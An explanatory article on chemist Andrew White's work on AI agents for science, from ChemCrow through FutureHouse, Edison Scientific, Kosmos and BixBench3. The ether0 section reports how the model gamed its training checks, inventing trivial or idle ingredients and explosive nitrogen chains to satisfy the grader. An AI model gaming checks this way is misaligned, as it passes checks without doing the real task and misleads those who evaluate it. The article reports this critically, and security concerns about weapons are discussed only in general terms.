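The Latent Space show notes call ChemCrow "the first Chemistry LLM agent" and date it to March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The ChemCrow preprint appeared in April, as did *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), which describes the system now known as Coscientist. The preprint server numbers papers in the order they arrive, and the Coscientist paper has the lower number. It also appeared in a journal first, in 2023, followed by ChemCrow in 2024.

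ChemCrow and Coscientist overlap heavily. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes Coscientist as several language models that search the web, read documents and run code to plan and carry out experiments, including well-known reactions for joining carbon atoms. ChemCrow had more chemistry tools and covered a wider range of tasks. Neither team had time to copy the other. Bran and colleagues cite Coscientist as contemporaneous and claim only "one of the first" such interactions with the physical world, which is correct, unlike the podcast's wording.

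Bran and colleagues published a version of ChemCrow with 12 of its tools. Because of safety concerns, the Coscientist team held back its code, data and prompts until later versions of its paper.

### The reaction in Washington

White told Latent Space that the paper "set off this crazy storm" among people already anxious about AI progress. He visited the White House and met several intelligence and security agencies. One asked how the technology would change explosives, and another whether it would shorten the time needed to develop a nuclear weapon. White answered that he wasn't really sure. He thought they had come to him because so few people were experts on AI and science.

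The January 2024 Rose-Hulman profile also mentions meetings with the White House, the National Security Council and foreign governments, but attributes them to his GPT-4 testing. The two accounts are compatible, and White is probably the source of both.

There is less support for the story that the paper reached the president. White said that the national security adviser, whom he named only as "Jake", presented it around the time of a White House meeting with technology executives. The notes for Latent Space give the surname, Sullivan, and a 30-minute slot, but they summarize White's own interview, so they are not independent confirmation. Rose-Hulman does not mention the president. White also said, with an "I guess", that it was the only time a paper had received its own block on the president's schedule, but it is hard to see how he could know.

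### His view of dual-use risk

By January 2026, White was less worried about the danger he had tested for in 2022. He told Latent Space that in 2023, a lack of knowledge mostly wasn't what held back people who wanted to cause harm. Much of the information was already public, and the hard part of making such weapons is usually the physical work.

He was less comfortable about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratories rarely write down. Other groups have tested models for this, and companies now filter such requests, but he still saw some risk, particularly from open models. He had not seen much evidence that language models were speeding up weapons work in practice. His view carries some weight because he has tested several of these models, but he also runs a company that sells scientific agents. People would do such work in secret, so a lack of public evidence is weak reassurance.

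White also described a second wave of concern, about models that help with troubleshooting in real time or with difficult computation. He said that some scenarios that had seemed far-fetched two years earlier were now realistic, and that nobody had solved them. He thought the US government was taking a slower and less intensive look at safety. Asked whether the subject needed more work, he said his worry came in waves and his opinion was "not formed fully".

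### "The future of chemistry is language"

White (2023) drew an optimistic lesson from the same experiments. In *The future of chemistry is language*, he argued that GPT-4 could carry out complex chemistry tasks from plain English instructions, and that this might transform the field. Chemists had spent years designing file formats and interfaces so that their programs could exchange data. He thought they could stop and "start using expressive natural language" instead.

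On the Latent Space podcast in 2026, he defended the essay. A drug project might involve a model of solubility, data on large populations, many papers and some code. He argued that only natural language can connect them all, because people invent new words whenever the old ones are inadequate. One of the hosts objected that chemists often think in diagrams. White replied that diagrams don't work for every molecule. Ferrocene, an iron compound, doesn't fit the usual drawing of atoms joined by bonds. Other molecules constantly change shape, and describing benzene requires accounting for its electrons. Fixing each problem takes a more detailed description, until the computer runs out of capacity. He said language offers a useful level of detail, neither too much nor too little.

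ChemCrow supports White's argument that language can connect different tools, since English was enough to link a search engine, a planning model and a robot. It gives less support to the idea that language can represent the chemistry itself, because ChemCrow had to convert the name DEET into SMILES before the planner could use it, and the planner was a specialist model trained on reactions. White conceded some of this when he allowed equations and SMILES to count as language. He said he likes to hold strong opinions because they let him move quickly, even when he suspects they are not fully correct, and that he would drop this one about language someday.

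## Cofounding FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

After ChemCrow, White took a sabbatical from Rochester and met with Sam Rodriques, who had been thinking about how to fund science outside universities and companies. White told The Cognitive Revolution that Rodriques was the first to write down the idea of a focused research organization, a nonprofit with roughly $20 million to $50 million and five years to solve one problem that neither universities nor companies will pay for. Rodriques had been considering microscopy, sequencing and brain research as subjects. White suggested automating science instead, and they pitched the idea to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who became the main funder. White (2026) puts the total raised at $35 million in *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale*, a set of slides from April.

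FutureHouse never quite fitted Rodriques's model. When Duoto asked about this in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists* in March 2025, Rodriques said that FutureHouse had no five-year limit, and that in 2023 the founders couldn't write clear milestones because they didn't know what would happen. They did announce a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous" AI systems for research. White says Rodriques now regrets saying ten years, because the work went so much faster.

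FutureHouse says it launched in September 2023 and was publicly announced that November. A later FutureHouse page about Rodriques dates the cofounding to November, which probably refers to the announcement. The University of Rochester's *Faculty Member is Helping Former Google CEO* (2023), published on 6 November, describes White as already on academic leave and serving as head of science.

### Why biology, and why not robots

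White chose biology partly because ideas are cheap to test there. Anyone who designs a protein can make it by a standard method, and he estimated that ordering the gene for a 100-amino-acid protein costs about $25. In chemistry, every new molecule needs its own synthesis, which may not work. He also said that biology never runs out of things to explain, whereas physicists try to reduce what they see to a few equations and pay a lot for their data.

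That complexity also made him doubt that intelligence alone could cure disease. Someone who has a protein's crystal structure still needs to know how the protein moves, how the cell chemically modifies it, and perhaps how a chain of water molecules carries protons to its active site. White did not expect a very intelligent model to "wake up one day" knowing how to cure cancer. He thought mathematics was different because a system could work alone and return proofs.

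He made a stronger version of the argument to Latent Space, saying that the top 1% of people at guessing the results of biology experiments do about as well as the top quarter. He gave no data for this. The argument is a convincing reason to think that finding a cure requires some measurements, but a more intelligent model might still need far fewer of them.

White was also "pretty bearish" on laboratory robots. He had watched many companies try to automate physical work and fail, and he thought FutureHouse could attempt only a limited number of grand challenges. FutureHouse uses ordinary robot arms and liquid handlers, and would buy a better system if someone else built one. By 2026 he thought even the original plan had been over-engineered, because a model can email a contract laboratory or watch a video of a person doing the experiment.

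### PaperQA2, Aviary and ether0

White's first plan was to build one agent for each part of the scientific process. PaperQA, which answers questions from scientific papers, was already running in January 2023. It searches the full text of papers, summarizes the passages related to the question, uses a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and cites a page for every sentence of its answer. At first it did about half as well as human experts. Its performance nearly doubled over the next year because the team got better at extracting text and finding open-access papers, not because of any breakthrough in the algorithm.

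PaperQA2 followed in 2024. White told Duoto that FutureHouse's latest models scored about 90% on LitQA, a set of about 250 difficult questions on the biology literature. He said PhD-level biologists, who were paid extra for doing well, scored about 67%. One such question asks what percentage of fruit flies with a certain mutation finish developing. White compared these questions to trivia. The team also had the system write encyclopedia articles on human genes, which did better than Wikipedia's in blind comparisons.

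Aviary is software for training agents. It separates the agent, which makes decisions and learns, from its environment, which holds the tools and the state of the task. The agent attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful choices more likely. The environment for protein design includes molecular dynamics, despite White's low opinion of the method. With modest computing budgets, open models trained in Aviary exceeded human performance on two tests, one of literature search and one of reasoning about DNA constructs.

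The team applied the same kind of training to chemistry to build ether0, a model that reads and writes molecular structures but reasons in English. White lists about 578,000 training problems, including predicting reactions, completing partial structures and changing a molecule to make it more soluble. He reports that the model could learn even tasks on which it started with zero accuracy.

The hard part was writing a check that the model could not cheat. In one task, ether0 had to propose a way to make a compound, and White described to Latent Space how each new rule failed:

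1. At first the model took the target compound, removed one atom, and listed the result as the ingredient to buy.
2. The team then required at least one ingredient to be purchasable. The model added nitrogen, which is easy to buy and took no part in the reaction.
3. When the purchasable ingredient also had to take part, the model added an acid that did nothing except move one atom.
4. The team finally required every ingredient to be purchasable, and White found himself building a catalogue of compounds that the training program could search fast enough.

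In another task, the model had to design a molecule with given numbers of each atom, and it kept putting the nitrogens in a row, forming chains that tend to be explosive. White had been telling colleagues that the six-nitrogen versions were impossible when one of them sent him a new *Nature* paper by chemists who had made a six-nitrogen compound. He still regards ether0's versions as cheating, since the model was only satisfying the check.

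### Robin and a drug for macular degeneration

Rodriques pushed the team to try the whole process at once, so they combined agents they already had into Robin. Robin lists many ideas, searches the literature to see whether anyone has tried or disproved them, and proposes experiments that the laboratory has the supplies to run. People do the experiments, then Robin analyses the data and proposes the next round.

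The team used it on dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease White described as a build-up of debris that the eye can't clear. After about four weeks of laboratory work, the best candidate was ripasudil, an existing drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. White overstated the result when he called ripasudil "a very good medicine" for the disease, because only a trial in patients could establish that.

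He also claimed that the mechanism was new, but people on X objected that a master's thesis from about 2012 had proposed it on page 38. White replied that he thought the thesis contained a typo and meant the wet form of the disease, but he conceded that there might be one earlier report. The objection weakens the claim that Robin made a discovery, but it doesn't affect the laboratory results. White says the idea came from listing many possibilities and filtering them, however, so he was never crediting Robin with sudden insight.

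White was more struck by how poorly experts had predicted the result. Ophthalmologists roughly agreed on the ten best hypotheses, but beyond that their rankings were "kind of noise", and their favourite was not the one that succeeded. He has since trusted checks against data more than people's preferences, although one disease is a small sample for that conclusion.

### How Kosmos works

A language model can take in only so much text at once, so a long investigation eventually loses track of what it has found. Robin's agents also shared little information with one another. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, address both problems with a "world model", a structured record that all the agents use. A run goes as follows:

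1. A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. Some agents search and read papers, while others write and run code to analyse the data.
3. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to the world model.
4. It consults the world model to choose the tasks for the next cycle.
5. When it judges the objective complete, it writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it.

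A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average it includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, which together produce 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers.

Edison's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), credits White with designing the world model and Ludovico Mitchener with leading the system's design and engineering. White gives Mitchener most of the credit for making the idea work. After several versions disappointed the team, Mitchener kept trying when the others took a break. The early versions relied on papers and couldn't test ideas until data analysis was added. White compares the world model to a shared code repository, which condenses everyone's changes into a current version. He calls its implementation "secret sauce", so outsiders can't tell how much of Kosmos's performance comes from it.

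In one run, scientists gave Kosmos data on gene activity in mice aged 6 to 28 months and asked why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are vulnerable to ageing. Kosmos found that a gene, *Atp10a*, was more active in these neurons than in less vulnerable ones. It found in the literature that the gene encodes a flippase, an enzyme that helps keep the two sides of a cell membrane different. The gene's activity fell with age, so Kosmos checked whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine more had declined too. It then proposed that the loss exposes a fatty molecule on the neuron's surface that prompts the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron.

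The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in another group's mouse data, and human Alzheimer's cases showed a similar trend. These are correlations in gene activity, and laboratory tests of the mechanism were still under way when Edison announced Kosmos.

The paper presents seven such findings and counts four as new. The other three reproduced work people had already done. For instance, on data from cooled mouse brains, Kosmos identified the same main metabolic change as the original researchers. Other runs included clear mistakes. In one on heart disease, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a particular binding site, but the standard databases predict no such site there.

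### How accurate Kosmos is

To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked each one supported or refuted. If they were unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again.

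The paper gives only percentages by type, but just one set of whole numbers fits them:

| Type of statement | Supported | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 statements, the interpretation figure is very uncertain. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 77%. But the weakness fits the evaluators' observation that Kosmos makes excessively strong claims. Mitchener and colleagues think it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

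When a host of Latent Space raised the low figure, White answered that 50% is "actually pretty good" because laboratory experiments usually have more than two possible outcomes. That would be a fair defence of a system that predicted experiments, but these statements had only two possible verdicts. He gave a better answer when he said that people often disagreed with Kosmos about whether a result was interesting, and that the team is now working on this kind of scientific taste.

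A discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims on average. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and the user wouldn't know which. The citations make it possible to check each claim, but someone with the right expertise still has to do it.

### "Six months in a day"

Edison's best-known claim for Kosmos is that it can do six months of a scientist's work in a day. The figure comes from a survey of seven beta users. Edison ran Kosmos on their research questions, showed them the results, and asked how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Their estimates for a 20-cycle run averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49.

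Rodriques and Hinks admit that such estimates are "intrinsically suspect" and offer two cross-checks. The first estimates how long a scientist would take to do the same work. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, 1,500 papers would take 375 hours and 166 analyses would take 332. The total of 707 hours is 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month. This is a poor measure of how much of the work was worth doing, because a good scientist would skip most of those papers and, according to Rodriques and Hinks, Kosmos often "goes down rabbit holes".

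Their other check uses the three findings that Kosmos reproduced, each of which had taken people about four months. This is better evidence, though nobody knows how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding. Rodriques and Hinks also say that all three were either unpublished or too recent for the models to have learned about them, but they contradict this earlier in the same post for one of the three, a study of connections between neurons. Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run on that study with older models and got the same two main results.

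None of these estimates subtracts the time people spend preparing the data and checking the reports. It seems that Kosmos can do an analysis that would take a person months, and that some of it will be wrong or irrelevant. FutureHouse now states the six-month figure as fact on its website, without mentioning the survey.

The users also estimated that the equivalent research time roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, so the last fifteen cycles together added about as much as the first five. Rodriques and Hinks suspect that running Kosmos for much longer would make the results worse.

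### BixBench3

In August 2026, Edison published *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), a much harder test of AI agents. Each of its 20 tasks is based on a published paper in computational biology. The agent receives the paper's raw data, a research objective and a general plan of analysis. It must produce 4 to 14 outputs, such as a table of genes whose activity changed, and a program compares them with the published versions. A task's score is the share of outputs that match.

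On Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), GPT 5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the 13 models at launch, 48%. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Across all models, scores fell from 30% for outputs made directly from the raw data to 24% for those that needed three or more stages of analysis. The weakest runs often stopped early or got stuck retrying the same step. Newer models led the online leaderboard as of its latest entry on 16 October, with Gemini 4 Argon at 52.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 50.2%.

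These scores are compatible with the 85.5% accuracy of Kosmos's data analysis. The Kosmos evaluators checked only statements that Kosmos made, whereas BixBench3 also penalizes an agent for what it fails to produce. Its grading is also strict, although specifying the methods in advance reduces the risk of failing an agent for using a valid alternative. Kosmos isn't on the leaderboard, and the version in the 2025 paper could not have handled the benchmark's datasets, which are at least 7 gigabytes and average 67. Koch notes that BixBench3 doesn't test whether an agent can choose questions worth asking. The accuracy check on Kosmos didn't test that either.

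### The spinout

In March 2025, Rodriques told Duoto that FutureHouse was a nonprofit because the founders did not want commercial pressure to affect the quality of the technology. He also expected demand to eventually force them to spin out a company. FutureHouse opened its agents to the public that May and announced Edison Scientific and Kosmos on 5 November.

Rodriques and White (2025) write in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that many users had asked them for more capacity, and that executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had contacted them. They thought it wrong to spend charitable money on payment systems and customer support, and they could raise private capital much faster. Some of the staff moved to Edison, while FutureHouse kept the basic research in biology.

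The founders would run both organizations "for the time being", with "strict controls" against self-dealing, private benefit and conflicts of interest, but they did not say what the controls were. The overlap also extends beyond the two founders. According to Edison Scientific, its head of go-to-market, Tony Kulesa, was a founding board member of FutureHouse and is a partner at Pillar VC, which invested in Edison at its founding. These ties make the lack of detail about the controls more important, though they are not evidence of wrongdoing.

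The company announced a $70 million seed round on 18 December. In *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*, Rodriques and White (2025) wrote that Triatomic Capital and Spark Capital led the round, alongside a large unnamed biotech investor. They said they wanted cures for all diseases by mid-century. By April 2026, Edison had 50 employees.

Edison Scientific then announced a partnership with the drug company Incyte on 19 May 2026. On 29 June, Edison Scientific (2026) announced another with Population Health Partners, an investment firm whose team was behind the obesity-drug company Metsera. The two firms plan to start new biotech companies and use Kosmos throughout, from choosing opportunities to preparing documents for regulators, but the announcement includes no results. Their first project concerns a drug candidate that had already reached clinical trials, so Kosmos did not discover it.

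### White's current posts

Edison Scientific still listed White as cofounder and chief technology officer in late October 2026. In July, he coauthored *Announcing Edison Advances* (White, Skarlinski and Hinks, 2026), the post that opened the company's research site. FutureHouse's profile of him listed him as cofounder and head of science in June 2026. His April slides also give both affiliations.

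Sources differ on White's status at Rochester because it has changed. According to his slides, he received tenure in 2020. He was on leave by November 2023, and he told Latent Space in January 2026 that he had resigned his tenured position "in June", when he and Rodriques cofounded Edison. That must mean June 2025, five months before they announced the company. In July 2026, the University of Rochester listed him among its adjunct and part-time faculty as a visiting associate professor, a title he can hold without tenure. Profiles that still describe him as on sabbatical are out of date.
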